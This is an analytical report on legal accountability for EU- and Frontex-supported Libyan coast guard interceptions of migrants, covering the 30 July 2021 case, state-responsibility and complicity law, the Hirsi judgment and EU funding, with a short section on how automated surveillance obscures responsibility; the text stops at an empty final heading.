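# Accountability when AI-driven border enforcement is outsourced to third countries: the EU, Frontex and Libya

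## Who does what when Europe outsources border control

Externalisation means paying, training, equipping or informing other countries so that they control migration towards Europe. EU law calls any country outside the Union a third country, and those taking part include Mauritania, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt. Some form of externalisation has been part of EU policy for at least three decades, according to *A Million Little Deals* (2026), a briefing from the German human rights group borderline-europe. Libya has the most evidence and the clearest division of labour. An EU agency watches the sea, private firms fly its aircraft, national rescue centres handle alerts, and Libyan crews catch the boats. The worst harm happens in Libyan detention, far from the European offices where some of the decisions are made.

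### One interception, 30 July 2021

On 30 July 2021 the Libyan coast guard stopped several boats in the central Mediterranean. The interception of one of them, a small wooden boat carrying about 20 people, is unusually well documented. A plane flying for Sea-Watch, a German rescue organisation, filmed the chase. Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics, a non-profit that uses maps and tracking data to investigate violence at borders, later reconstructed the day from flight tracks, survivors' testimony, classified EU documents and Frontex's incident database. Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, is an EU body that supports member states and runs its own aerial surveillance. The interception went roughly as follows.

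1. An aircraft finds the boat. Frontex charters several planes and a Heron drone from private companies; Border Forensics' *Airborne Complicity* names DEA Aviation and ADAS, a subsidiary of Airbus. The drone has its ground station at Malta's airport. Its track that day indicates that it most likely detected at least two boats that Libyan forces then intercepted.
2. People, in some systems with the help of software, interpret the image. The aircraft send video to a situation centre at Frontex headquarters in Warsaw. In the published evidence on this boat, people do the watching.
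3. Frontex passes on the position. Staff in Warsaw decide when to raise an alert and whom to tell. Sea-Watch asked for the records and learned that they include 36 documents of communication between Frontex and the Libyan, Italian and Maltese authorities on that one day. Its own ship, the Sea-Watch 3, was close by and ready to help, and heard nothing from Frontex.
4. A rescue coordination centre takes charge, or should. Coastal states run these centres, each for its own stretch of sea. The boat was in Malta's stretch, as Human Rights Watch (2024) points out, so coordinating a rescue was Malta's job. What the Maltese authorities knew, and when, remains open, because their exchanges with Frontex are among the records that Frontex kept back.
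5. A Libyan patrol boat picks the people up. The *Ras Jadir* caught up with the wooden boat and its crew forced the 20 or so men to board. Italy had donated the vessel, and the EU's naval mission, EUNAVFOR MED, had trained the coast guard that sailed it, according to Human Rights Watch (2022).
6. Libyan officers take the people back to shore, where detention almost certainly awaits them. Libyan forces returned at least 228 people that day, by the count of Human Rights Watch (2022), and EUobserver relates the investigators' finding that people from the wooden boat suffered torture after their return.

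The evidence is stronger for the pick-up, which was filmed, than for the detection, which is inferred. Frontex's database records that its aircraft detected five boats that day, and the coordinates of five interceptions in the classified EU documents seem to match at least three odd patterns in the drone's flight. Border Forensics accepts that only further disclosure by Frontex could show what part the surveillance played in each interception.

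Sea-Watch went to court after Frontex refused to give it 73 documents, chiefly on grounds of public security. In April 2024 the EU's General Court upheld nearly all of the refusal. It annulled the decision only for pictures and videos, because Frontex had failed to mention some of the photographs it held (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court partially annuls the Frontex decision*, 2024). The public can therefore observe the Libyan end of the operation but largely has to guess how somebody in Warsaw chose whom to call.

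The day was not exceptional. In *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye*, the journalists Fayol and Harari (2026) used leaked files from Operation Irini, the current EU naval mission off Libya, to count at least 452 boats that Libyan forces intercepted between 2019 and 2024 after Frontex had first detected them.

### Pushbacks, pullbacks and rescue regions

The interception on 30 July was a pullback, in which a third country's forces intercept people and return them to that country before they reach Europe. In a pushback, European authorities themselves force people back across a border without examining their claims. Much of the legal difficulty comes from this difference. A pushback puts a European officer at the scene, with a flag and a chain of command, whereas in a pullback the only officers at the scene are Libyan, and Europe contributes a camera, a message and a boat transferred years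 before. Border Forensics calls this "refoulement by proxy".

The phrase plays on non-refoulement, the rule that forbids sending anyone to a place where they face a real risk of persecution, torture or similar harm. The rule applies wherever a state exercises jurisdiction, including on the high seas (Picard, 2026, *EU Border Externalisation Is Testing the Migration Pact's Own Human Rights Commitments*). There is little doubt that Libya is such a place. *Migrants in Libya victims of "violent business model"*, a press release from the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) on a February 2026 report, describes trafficking networks, often with ties to the authorities, that round people up and move them to detention without due process, often at gunpoint. ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations, quotes Suki Nagra, the UN human rights representative for Libya, as saying on the same occasion that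 her office does not consider the country a safe place for disembarkation.

A search and rescue region is a stretch of sea in which one state has agreed to coordinate rescues through its rescue coordination centre. The state has a duty to organise help there but does not own the water. The region's boundaries determine who should answer a distress call. In the Irini files, Fayol and Harari found at least 54 cases in which Libyan forces acted outside the Libyan region. A Libyan crew picked up the 20 people on the wooden boat outside that region, in waters where Malta had the coordinating role.

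It also matters whether Libya has a recognised rescue coordination centre. Statewatch's *Revealed* (2026) published a May 2026 arrangement between Operation Irini and Libyan maritime authorities that provides for training and for equipping such centres. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that obtains and publishes EU documents, links the arrangement to a plan for a centre in Benghazi, in the part of Libya that General Khalifa Haftar controls. If that centre were recognised, other states would regard Haftar's forces as in charge of rescues off that coast. Statewatch interprets this as a way for the EU to have departures stopped without official complicity. Whatever the EU's motive, once a Libyan centre has the coordinating role, a European agency that sends it a boat's position can say that it told the competent authority.

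### The bodies behind the chain

Several of the contributors were far from the boat. The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages much of the funding for partner forces and has declined calls to suspend cooperation with the Libyan coast guard. Operation Irini, which is run from a military base in Rome, began in 2020 to enforce a UN arms embargo on Libya. It now also trains Libyan crews and, according to the Commission, holds monthly talks with coast guard units in western and eastern Libya. Italy supplied the patrol boat and received alerts. Malta hosted the drone and was responsible for the region.

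Borderline-europe describes the Libyan "coast guard" as a collection of militias and other armed groups under one name. Forces loyal to the Tripoli government work in the west, and Haftar's forces, which oppose that government, hold the east. For years one of the commanders was Abd al-Rahman al-Milad, known as Bija, who was under UN sanctions for his role in a network that trafficked people and oil. Gunmen killed him south of Tripoli in September 2024. UN investigators put the number of detention sites at around 40, some official and some unofficial, according to The Express Tribune (2026). A detainee may therefore have trouble naming the body detaining them, let alone the one that supplied the coordinates.

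Libya is one of many countries covered by the Commission's January 2026 update for member states, which Statewatch's *How the EU coordinates migration control around Africa* (2026) summarises. The update includes a migration measure for the EU's southern neighbours worth 675 million euros for 2025 to 2027, and actions benefiting Libya worth about 220 million, although borderline-europe warns that this sum covers several programmes and not migration alone. The EU agreed on 210 million euros for Mauritania. Frontex began an aerial surveillance pilot with Cabo Verde in November 2025, posted a liaison officer to Morocco, and is negotiating working arrangements with Mauritania and the Gambia. *New action plan for more Frontex and "crisis response"* (Monroy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission presented a plan to extend Eurosur, the EU's network for exchanging border surveillance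 information, to third countries. A month later the Commission proposed a Frontex with 30,000 officers and joint purchasing that includes AI-enabled tools, according to *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Months before both plans, in February 2026, the UN human rights office had asked the EU for a moratorium on interceptions and returns to Libya until adequate safeguards exist (UNOG, the UN's Geneva office, 2026).

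### Four questions that people run together

Human Rights Watch (2022) calls Frontex complicit in the abuse of people returned to Libya, and Amnesty International said the same of the EU in June 2026, according to The Star's *Amnesty calls EU complicit in new Libyan crackdown on migrants* (2026). In international law, complicity means knowingly aiding or assisting another state's or organisation's wrongful act, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Before a court could agree with the critics, it would have to separate questions that the everyday meaning combines: who caused the harm, whose act it was in law, who owed the victim a duty, and whom the victim can sue and where.

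Causing harm is the loosest of these relations, and several parties can cause the same harm. The guard who beats a detainee causes harm, and so, less directly, do the crew that delivered the detainee and whoever told the crew where to sail. It is difficult to show that the earlier contributions made a difference. Border Forensics found that Libyan forces tend to intercept more boats on days when Frontex flies more hours. This supports the general claim that aerial surveillance contributes to interceptions, but it can't establish whether the *Ras Jadir* would have found the wooden boat without a European aircraft overhead.

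In law, attribution means treating the act of a person or body as the act of a state or organisation. A Libyan crew does not become an Italian or European agent just because it has an Italian boat and European training. The 2001 rules on state responsibility require a much closer tie. On the ordinary reading, the seizure was Libya's act and the decision to send an alert was Frontex's. When a militia carries out the seizure, it is uncertain whether the act is Libya's.

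A state owes a person rights under human rights treaties only if that person is within its jurisdiction, which requires some link between them. In its 2012 Hirsi judgment, the European Court of Human Rights found such a link where Italian ships had taken migrants on board. A drone that only films migrants creates a much weaker link. Other duties apply without this link. Malta had to coordinate rescue in its region whoever was in the boat, and the Frontex regulation requires the agency to manage borders in full compliance with fundamental rights.

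Frontex's main defence is that maritime law obliges it to alert the competent coastal authorities when it sees people in distress. Human Rights Watch replies that Frontex must reconcile this obligation with the ban on refoulement, and that it could also have alerted rescue organisations and every ship nearby. The two sides could agree on every fact of 30 July and still disagree about which duty governs the alert. Human Rights Watch's argument seems stronger than Frontex's for a boat like this one, with a rescue ship close by, but it has less force when the only vessel within reach is Libyan.

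The choice of court depends on the defendant. Claims against Frontex go to the EU courts in Luxembourg, where the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled on one such case last December. Complaints against Italy or Malta can go to their own courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, but Libya has not joined the convention that court applies. The International Criminal Court tries individuals. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organisation, filed a complaint there in November 2022 arguing European responsibility for crimes against migrants in Libya. The facts and the duty are fairly plain in a case against the Libyan crew, but it is hard to name a court that a detainee could realistically reach. Frontex can be taken to court, but almost everything else about a case against it is in dispute.

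### What an automated step changes

Software can enter the chain in three ways. It can detect a vessel in camera or satellite images, identify a person by matching a face or fingerprint to a stored record after someone has stopped them, or predict where a vessel will be or which traveller deserves a closer look. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature and finds all three in use or under test. Eurosur's services include automated vessel detection, alerts for unusual behaviour and location prediction. The review stresses that border monitoring is not fully automated, since specialists in Warsaw follow the incoming information.

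Even so, a single automated step can make a decision hard to trace. An officer's decision leaves an email, a log entry or at least a memory that a court can examine. A software alert depends on training data, a threshold and a program version, which may come from different firms at different times, and the officer who acts on it may be unable to explain it. Yang and colleagues warn that the reasons for such outputs can stay secret, which makes legal remedies harder to use, and that the people affected do not automatically learn what developers know about how a system works.

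A boat that the program fails to flag is even harder to trace, because nobody has decided to ignore it and there may be no record for a victim's family to request. Each party can then describe its role honestly without accepting responsibility. The supplier sold a tool that only advises, the operator followed the alerts it received, and the agency relied on both. These accounts do not excuse anyone in law, but the software adds technical records to the evidence at issue in a case like that of 30 July, in which Frontex already withheld nearly everything. The pattern-recognition software in the published evidence on that day came from the investigators at Border Forensics, who wrote code to find the loops and U-turns in flight tracks that show an aircraft taking a second look at something.

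### Beyond migration

The same arrangement can be used outside the Mediterranean and on people who are not migrants. A government can give a neighbour's police a face-matching system, a watchlist or a live drone feed, and leave the arrests to them. The government gets the result it wanted without its own officers ever meeting the person arrested, and that person faces the same four questions as a passenger on the wooden boat. Equipment and mandates also come to serve new purposes. Operation Irini's core task is to help stop weapons reaching Libya, but its mandate also covers training the Libyan coast guard and, since March 2025, helping to monitor other illicit activities at sea.

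## 2001 to 2012: the rules on responsibility and the Hirsi judgment

The law that applies to the seizure of the wooden boat is older than the surveillance flights. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law, wrote much of it. The commission finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001 and a companion set on international organisations in 2011. Neither set is a treaty, so their legal force depends on how far courts and governments accept them as customary international law.

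Other rules, such as the ban on torture, determine what states may not do. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation that binds it. Later articles cover who else may be responsible and what the responsible states owe.

### Whose act an interception is

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's (2001) articles on state responsibility, whatever a state organ does is the state's act. Under Article 7, this holds even when an officer disobeys instructions, as long as the officer was acting in an official capacity. If a guard acting in that capacity at an official Libyan detention centre beats a detainee against orders, the beating is still Libya's act.

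Libya's armed groups fit these rules less well. Article 5 attributes a militia's conduct to Libya if Libyan law empowers the militia to police the sea. A militia that steps in where officials have disappeared may be covered by Article 9, which the commission meant for rare situations such as revolution or foreign occupation. Under Article 10, an insurrectional movement's conduct is attributed to a state only if the movement becomes the new government or founds a new state. Haftar's forces could fall under Article 10, in which case Libya would not be responsible if they seized a boat off Benghazi. That would also help European governments avoid responsibility, because the commission's rule on complicity covers only help that one state gives another.

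Under Article 8, a Libyan crew's conduct might be attributed to a European state. The article covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. How much control this requires was a central issue when Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels it financed, but not for everything the contras did, because a general situation of dependence and support was not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test in its *Tadić* judgment. This test was "overall control", which means helping to plan and supervise a force's operations as well as financing and equipping it. The commission pointed out that the tribunal was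 trying individuals and addressing a different legal question.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) returned to the stricter test in 2007, when it decided Bosnia and Herzegovina's case over the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had financed the Bosnian Serb forces and paid some of their officers, but the court held that this did not make their crimes attributable to Belgrade. Under the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a claimant must show instructions or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that overall control should suffice where a state and an armed group share ethnicity and a criminal purpose.

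Passing on a boat's position does not meet either test. An order to seize a particular boat would be a harder case, because Article 8 lists instructions separately from control. The messages of 30 July 2021 that Frontex withheld might show whether it sent more than an alert. If the crew belongs to the Libyan state, a European government would be responsible under the separate Article 17 only if it had directed and controlled Libya itself. The International Law Commission's commentary (2007) limits that article to domination over the wrongful conduct, so oversight, influence or concern is not enough.

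### Complicity on its own terms

Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state in a wrongful act commits a separate wrong if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful had it acted itself. Libya once relied on the same idea. After American aircraft bombed Tripoli in 1986, Libya told Britain, which had lent its air bases, that it would hold Britain partly responsible. The British government replied that the raid was lawful self-defence, so in its view Britain had not assisted a wrongful act.

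The commission requires the help to contribute significantly to the wrongful act, but the help need not be essential. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, sees little doubt that passing on intelligence can qualify. He was writing about armies, but a patrol crew uses a boat's coordinates as a drone pilot uses a target's location. Proving the contribution is difficult, as it is with the drone and the *Ras Jadir*. A claimant who proves it may still recover little. The commission would not make the helper compensate for a wrongful act that would clearly have happened anyway, and in general the helper pays only for the results of its own conduct.

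Milanovic also reads the commission as requiring a positive act for assistance. On that reading, Frontex's alert to the Libyans could be assistance but its silence towards the Sea-Watch 3 could not, although the silence may have mattered just as much to the people in the boat. To be wrongful, the silence would have to breach some other duty, such as one on rescue.

The obligation must bind both states, though it can come from different treaties. The choice of wrongful act therefore matters. Libya has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights or the 1951 Refugee Convention. Also, a Libyan crew that takes people back to Libya does not send them to another country, so the term "refoulement" describes this poorly. Torture and arbitrary detention are better candidates, because Libya and the EU's member states have all joined UN treaties that forbid them. But both happen later and often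 at the hands of other people, which makes the causal chain from the coordinates to the injury longer. Detention is easier to connect to an alert than torture is, because it so regularly follows a return.

### Knowledge or intent

Most of the argument about Article 16 concerns what the assisting state must know or intend. The text requires only knowledge, but the commission's commentary adds that the state must give the aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and that the relevant officials must have intended this. A government that sells weapons to a buyer it knows will use them to commit war crimes is complicit under the text, but under the commentary it may escape responsibility by showing that it only wanted the money.

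Scholars who regard knowledge as sufficient find that result unacceptable. They give the text priority over the commentary because the commission scrutinised it more closely. They add that customary criminal law already punishes individuals who knowingly help, and that it would be strange to convict an official but not hold the state responsible. Their opponents reply that governments constantly help partners that break the law, and that a knowledge test would discourage useful cooperation, such as counterterrorism. They think a rule requiring intent is the most that all states could agree to. Most states have not taken a position. Nolte and Aust, in a joint article on complicity, consider the rules "not sufficiently developed" to give clear-cut answers in several contested cases.

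The ICJ could have settled the matter in the Srebrenica case, where Bosnia also alleged complicity. It applied Article 16 by analogy, since the Bosnian Serb forces were not a state, and held that an accomplice to genocide must at least know of the killers' genocidal intent, but it left open whether the accomplice must share that intent. Bosnia lost on complicity because it had not shown conclusively that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica when Bosnian Serb officers made it. Two of the judges who would have found complicity, Keith (2007) in *Declaration of Judge Keith* and Bennouna in *Declaration of Judge Bennouna*, insisted that knowledge is enough. Bennouna reasoned that requiring shared intent would turn the accomplice into a co-perpetrator.

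In the ICJ's unofficial summary of that case, it is enough that the accomplice "was aware or should have been aware" of the intent, but the passage of the judgment that Milanovic quotes has only "was aware". The difference would matter a good deal for Libya, because "should have been aware" would cover an agency that avoided reading the UN's reports. André Nollkaemper and colleagues proposed a similar test in their *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, which are scholars' proposals and are not binding. Milanovic objects that such a test would reduce complicity to negligence, for breaches of trade law as much as for torture.

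He himself argues that the law need not choose between knowledge and intent, because many legal systems treat people as intending whatever they are practically certain their act will bring about. He would therefore accept any of three states of mind: purpose, practical certainty, or a deliberate refusal to find out. He tests this on a state that shares intelligence with a partner who then tortures a prisoner, using eight combinations of what the first state knows and wants. In the first five, that state is complicit. In the other three it has only accepted a risk, which he thinks is too little for a rule that covers every branch of international law.

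An officer in Warsaw who sends Libyan forces a boat's position presumably wants the people rescued, so there is no complicity under a test of purpose. Under Milanovic's test, as under a plain knowledge test, complicity depends on how sure the officer was of what would follow. Detention after a return looks close to certain, while torture of any particular passenger is a serious risk but perhaps no more. The same message could therefore amount to complicity in arbitrary detention but not in torture. That result is uncomfortable, but the rule seems to lead to it.

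Automation would probably change less here than one might expect. Milanovic points out that states know things only through people, and a court can find fault without naming the official. An accomplice also need not foresee the place and time of each crime, provided it knows the general type. If software forwarded positions that nobody looked at, a court could ask what the people who set up and ran the feed knew about those who received it.

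The court did hold Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. Failure to prevent is easier to establish than complicity. But the court derived the duty to prevent from the Genocide Convention and did not extend it to other wrongs, which limits its use to anyone arguing that Europe's money gives it influence in Tripoli. Bosnia received no compensation, because the court could not be sure that an effort by Serbia would have averted the killings.

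Complicity is also hard to litigate at the ICJ, which will not rule on one state's responsibility if it must first decide whether a state that is not party to the case acted lawfully. This rule, called the Monetary Gold principle after a 1954 case, applies to nearly all complicity claims, because the helper is responsible only if the other state acted unlawfully. The commission acknowledged the practical difficulty and noted that governments can still protest through diplomatic channels. Such protests are of little use to detainees, who cannot bring cases to the ICJ themselves.

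Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state may hold each of them responsible but may not recover more than its total loss. The article suits a joint patrol better than an alert followed by a seizure, which are two acts by two states. It also leaves much unsettled about who pays what, and proposals for joint and several liability try to settle this.

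### When the helper is the EU

The International Law Commission's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) extend much of this to bodies such as the EU. They define an international organisation as one established by a treaty or similar instrument and with its own international legal personality. Frontex was created by an EU regulation, so in international law the EU is the more natural defendant. Article 14 repeats the complicity rule almost word for word, but applies it to organisations that give the help. An alert from Frontex therefore raises the same questions as one from Italy, including the unresolved one about intent. As early as June 2011, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised inadequate human rights guarantees in the joint operations that Frontex coordinated.

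Article 17 is of limited use here. It makes an organisation responsible if it circumvents one of its own obligations by binding its members to do what it may not do itself, or by authorising them to do it, provided they act on the authorisation. The article could cover an EU decision that required Italy or Malta to hand people over to Libyan crews, but hardly a message with coordinates. It would not cover an agreement with Tripoli, because Libya is not an EU member. The commission also reads "circumvent" as implying an intention to exploit the members' separate legal personality, so a claimant would have to prove that intention.

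These articles have less weight than the older ones. The International Law Commission (2011) itself warned that they did not necessarily have the same authority yet, because it had less practice to build on.

### Control of territory, control of persons

The European Convention on Human Rights is more useful to a passenger on the boat because individuals can sue under it. Article 1 obliges states to secure the convention's rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", which normally means on their territory. Biondi (2025), in *A Sound Legal Argument, but the Wrong Medium*, sets out the two main exceptions that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg accepts: when a state has effective control of territory abroad, and when its agents have authority and control over a person.

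*Banković and Others v. Belgium* (2001) shows how narrow the exceptions can be. In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed 16 people. A survivor and relatives of the dead sued NATO's European members, arguing that a state's duties should grow with the control it exercises. The court refused to divide up the convention's rights in that way. It declared the case inadmissible because the bombing had not brought the victims within the jurisdiction of the states they were suing.

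The court moved some distance from this in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011), which concerned six Iraqi civilians who died in and around Basra in 2003, when Britain was responsible for keeping order there. Because Britain was exercising powers that normally belong to a government, the court held that its soldiers' security operations created a jurisdictional link with the people who died. It also accepted that a state that controls a person but not the territory owes that person the rights relevant to the situation. A year earlier, in *Medvedyev and Others v. France*, it had found that France had jurisdiction over the crew of a suspected drug ship that the French navy seized in the Atlantic and brought to Brest.

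A surveillance drone over the Mediterranean is much closer to *Banković* than to the other two cases, because no state governs the high seas and the aircraft doesn't detain anyone. If bombing people did not bring them within a state's jurisdiction in *Banković*, filming them is unlikely to. In *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, survivors made a similar argument, that alerts from Rome's rescue centre had brought them within Italy's jurisdiction, and the court rejected it.

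In *Judging a Ghost* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the legal researcher Fabian Endemann points out that this fits poorly with complicity. Complicity presupposes that another state is in control, but under Article 1 that control places the victim outside the European state's jurisdiction. The Strasbourg court has usually avoided the problem by examining the European state's own conduct. In *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), for example, it held that a state itself breaches the ban on torture and inhuman treatment if it removes a person to a country where there is a real risk of such treatment. This method works for people whom a European state removes, but does little for those with whom it never has direct contact.

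### Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy

*Case of Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy* (2012), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, describes how Italy returned the applicants to Libya. On 6 May 2009, Italian revenue police and coastguard ships stopped three vessels carrying about 200 people who had left Libya. The vessels were 35 nautical miles south of Lampedusa, in Malta's search and rescue region. Italian personnel moved the passengers to Italian military ships, confiscated their belongings, including identity documents, and took them on a ten-hour voyage to Tripoli. According to the applicants, nobody asked who they were or told them where they were going. They objected to the handover in Tripoli, and the Italians forced them off the ships.

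Eleven Somalis and thirteen Eritreans applied to the European Court of Human Rights within three weeks of Italy returning them to Libya. Two of them died in unknown circumstances before the court ruled. The UN refugee agency's office in Tripoli recognised fourteen of them as refugees in the months after their return. One applicant, Ermias Berhane, later crossed the Mediterranean again and reached Italy, where a board granted him refugee status on 21 June 2011, the day before the court heard the case.

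The Italian government argued that it had been rescuing people on the high seas and had never had the kind of control that jurisdiction requires. The court disagreed. A ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, and Italy's navigation code treats Italian vessels there as Italian territory. The crews were Italian military personnel, and the migrants were under Italy's continuous and exclusive control, in law and in fact, from the moment they boarded until the handover in Tripoli. Calling the operation a rescue did not change this. Italy could not rely on its agreements with Libya either, since a state cannot escape its convention duties by making incompatible promises to another state.

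The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, was unanimous on the substance, according to Strasbourg Observers (2012), which called this the court's first judgment on interception at sea. Italy had breached Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, by exposing the applicants to ill-treatment in Libya and to the risk that Libya would send them on to Somalia or Eritrea. By removing them without examining anyone's individual situation, it had carried out a collective expulsion, which Article 4 of Protocol No. 4 forbids. It had also left them without an effective remedy, contrary to Article 13. The court found that the Italian authorities knew or should have known what awaited irregular migrants in Libya. Lawyers still dispute whether that standard belongs in Article 16, but it was enough here because Italy itself had carried out the removal.

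The court struck out the claims of two applicants who had died and ordered Italy to pay each of the others 15,000 euros. It also told the Italian government to seek assurances from Libya that those applicants would not suffer ill-treatment or arbitrary repatriation. By then the lawyers could reach only six of them.

### Was later outsourcing built around the ruling?

Critics of externalisation often argue that governments concluded from *Hirsi* that the convention would not apply if they kept migrants off European ships. Later events fit this argument closely. In 2009 Italian sailors carried people back from Malta's rescue region to Tripoli, and in 2021 a Libyan crew did the same from that region in a vessel Italy had donated.

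In an agreement of December 2007, more than four years before the Hirsi judgment, Italy promised Libya the temporary use of six ships for patrols with mixed crews and undertook to hand over three unmarked ships for three years. A protocol of February 2009 made the transfer permanent and put patrols in Libyan and international waters under Libyan supervision, with Italians taking part. Italy also undertook to encourage the EU to conclude its own framework agreement with Libya. The outsourced model already existed on paper when the three vessels in the Hirsi case left Libya in May 2009, and it cannot have been a response to the judgment. According to Italy's defence minister, the agreements were suspended after the events of 2011, when the uprising against Gaddafi began, so the ruling did not end the direct pushbacks either.

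The governments' own account has weaknesses too. In May 2009 Italy's interior minister presented the operations to the Senate as migration control under the agreements with Libya. The minister reported that more than 471 people had been sent back in five days and that landings that month were a fifth of the number a year earlier, and said the policy discouraged smugglers and helped save lives. In Strasbourg the government described the same operations as rescues. Frontex similarly defends its alerts by saying that maritime law obliges it to send them. That defence is stronger for an agency that only reports a position than it was for a navy that chose where to land people, but *Hirsi* is a good reason not to treat the matter as settled because an operation is called a rescue.

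The record supports a modest version of the critics' claim. Outsourcing predated *Hirsi*, since Italy's 2009 policy already used both Italian and Libyan ships, but the judgment made using the Italian ships legally risky and left the use of Libyan ones almost untouched. A government that wanted fewer arrivals, as Italy openly did, had a reason to keep relying on Libyan ships even without a secret plan. Proof that officials chose Libyan ships in order to avoid the court would have to come from internal papers. It would matter for a claim of circumvention under Article 17 of the 2011 articles, but not in Strasbourg, where jurisdiction depends on whether a state has control, whatever its reasons for not having it.

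In a separate opinion in *Hirsi*, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque argued that the convention should also apply when a state provides money, equipment or staff for immigration control that other states or international organisations carry out on its behalf. None of the other sixteen judges joined his opinion.

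## Since 2015: money, boats and databases for partner governments

Three years after *Hirsi*, the EU began paying and equipping other governments to control migration on a much larger scale than Italy had. In November 2015 the Commission, 25 member states, Norway and Switzerland signed the agreement behind the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa. The fund started with 1.8 billion euros, grew to more than 5 billion and supported 248 programmes in 27 countries, according to *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024) by the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money.

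Many of these programmes had nothing to do with border police. The auditors found boreholes in Ethiopia, a poultry farm, the restoration of a Roman theatre in Libya and a school without electricity that had received a blender. About 31 per cent of the money went to "improved migration management", which includes border control but also help for migrants who return home.

### From project document to patrol boat

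A project usually starts in an EU delegation, the Union's equivalent of an embassy, where staff draft an "action document" that describes the project and its risks. Commission experts review the draft, which then goes to a committee for the region. The Commission chairs the committee, donor governments vote and African governments attend as observers. Once the committee agrees, the Commission signs a contract with an implementing partner, which buys the equipment and organises the training.

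The partner may be a UN agency, a member state's development agency or a company such as Civipol, a consultancy attached to the French interior ministry. The Italian interior ministry ran the main border programme in Libya, and Italy, as a donor, also had a vote on the committee that approved it.

About 88 per cent of the fund came from the EU's budget and the European Development Fund, and the Commission reported all of it as development aid to the OECD, which keeps the international aid statistics. Under the principles for such aid, donors should not use it to push their own migration agenda. The auditors found activities that did not qualify as development aid in three of the projects they sampled, including border control that at least partly served the donors' interests.

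The fund signed its last contracts for operations in December 2021, and its projects ran until the end of 2025. Most new money comes from a larger instrument called NDICI-Global Europe, worth 79.5 billion euros, with a target of spending a tenth of its budget on migration and displacement. Other funds contribute too. In April 2026 the Council, where the member states' governments meet, approved 15 million euros from the European Peace Facility for Senegal's armed forces, according to Statewatch's *Outsourcing Borders* (2026). Most of that sum appears to be for naval equipment, including surveillance systems.

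### Italy's memorandum and Libya's rescue region

Italy also dealt directly with Tripoli, where Fayez al-Sarraj led the UN-backed government. On 2 February 2017 he and Italy's prime minister, Paolo Gentiloni, signed a memorandum on migration. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Libya Memorandum renewed, how the rules on migrants written by Minniti work* credits the text to Marco Minniti, Gentiloni's interior minister. Under the memorandum, Italy gives the Libyan coast guard material and technical support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Italy End Border Control Pact with Libya* (2025). The Italian daily il manifesto put the allocations for the coast guard at about 150 million euros over the first three years, but said nobody knew exactly how much money was circulating.

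The memorandum renews automatically every three years unless one of the governments objects. In October 2025 Italy's opposition parties tried to end it, citing human rights violations. The Chamber of Deputies backed renewal by 153 votes to 112, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Italian parliament approves the renewal of migration MoU* (2025), and the deadline of 2 November passed without an objection. Gentiloni belonged to the centre-left Democratic Party when he signed the memorandum. The party now opposes it, but Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition has kept it.

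The EU's own border programme in Libya began in 2017, when the trust fund allocated more than 42 million euros to its first phase. A second phase added 16.8 million. The money was for boats, vehicles, training and a rescue coordination centre, but it was spent slowly. The first force at sea to benefit was the smaller General Administration for Coastal Security, which received training and repaired boats from 2018. The Libyan coast guard received its first boat from the fund in June 2023, almost two years after its patrol boat *Ras Jadir* caught the wooden boat in July 2021.

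Deliveries have since sped up. In May 2026 the Commission told an expert group on search and rescue that the two Libyan forces had received 25 EU-funded boats, including five large patrol boats, and that the programme had trained more than 200 officers. A successor programme worth 25 million euros started in January 2026, according to Statewatch.

Libya also acquired a search and rescue region. Tripoli notified the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, of the region in 2017, and it has appeared in the IMO's database since June 2018. The IMO publishes the information governments submit but does not certify that a country can run rescues.

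Libya's ability to coordinate rescues there lagged far behind. Equipment for a coordination centre in Tripoli arrived in December 2021, but the auditors later found it in locked containers. Their 2024 report concluded that the centre was not yet operational and that Libya had no national coordination centre. In May 2026 the Commission described the ten containers as a mobile centre with offices, a training room and a surveillance and communication tower. But in March 2026 an EU file still referred to "deficiencies" in the coast guard's centre in western Libya. Statewatch found that passage in the parts the Council had blacked out when it released the heavily redacted file.

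If nobody in Tripoli could coordinate a rescue, Frontex did not arrange one by alerting Tripoli. EU officials were well placed to know the state of the centre there, which the EU was paying for. Frontex's defence that it alerts the competent authority is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2021, provided the centre now works as described.

### Databases and phone tools in West Africa

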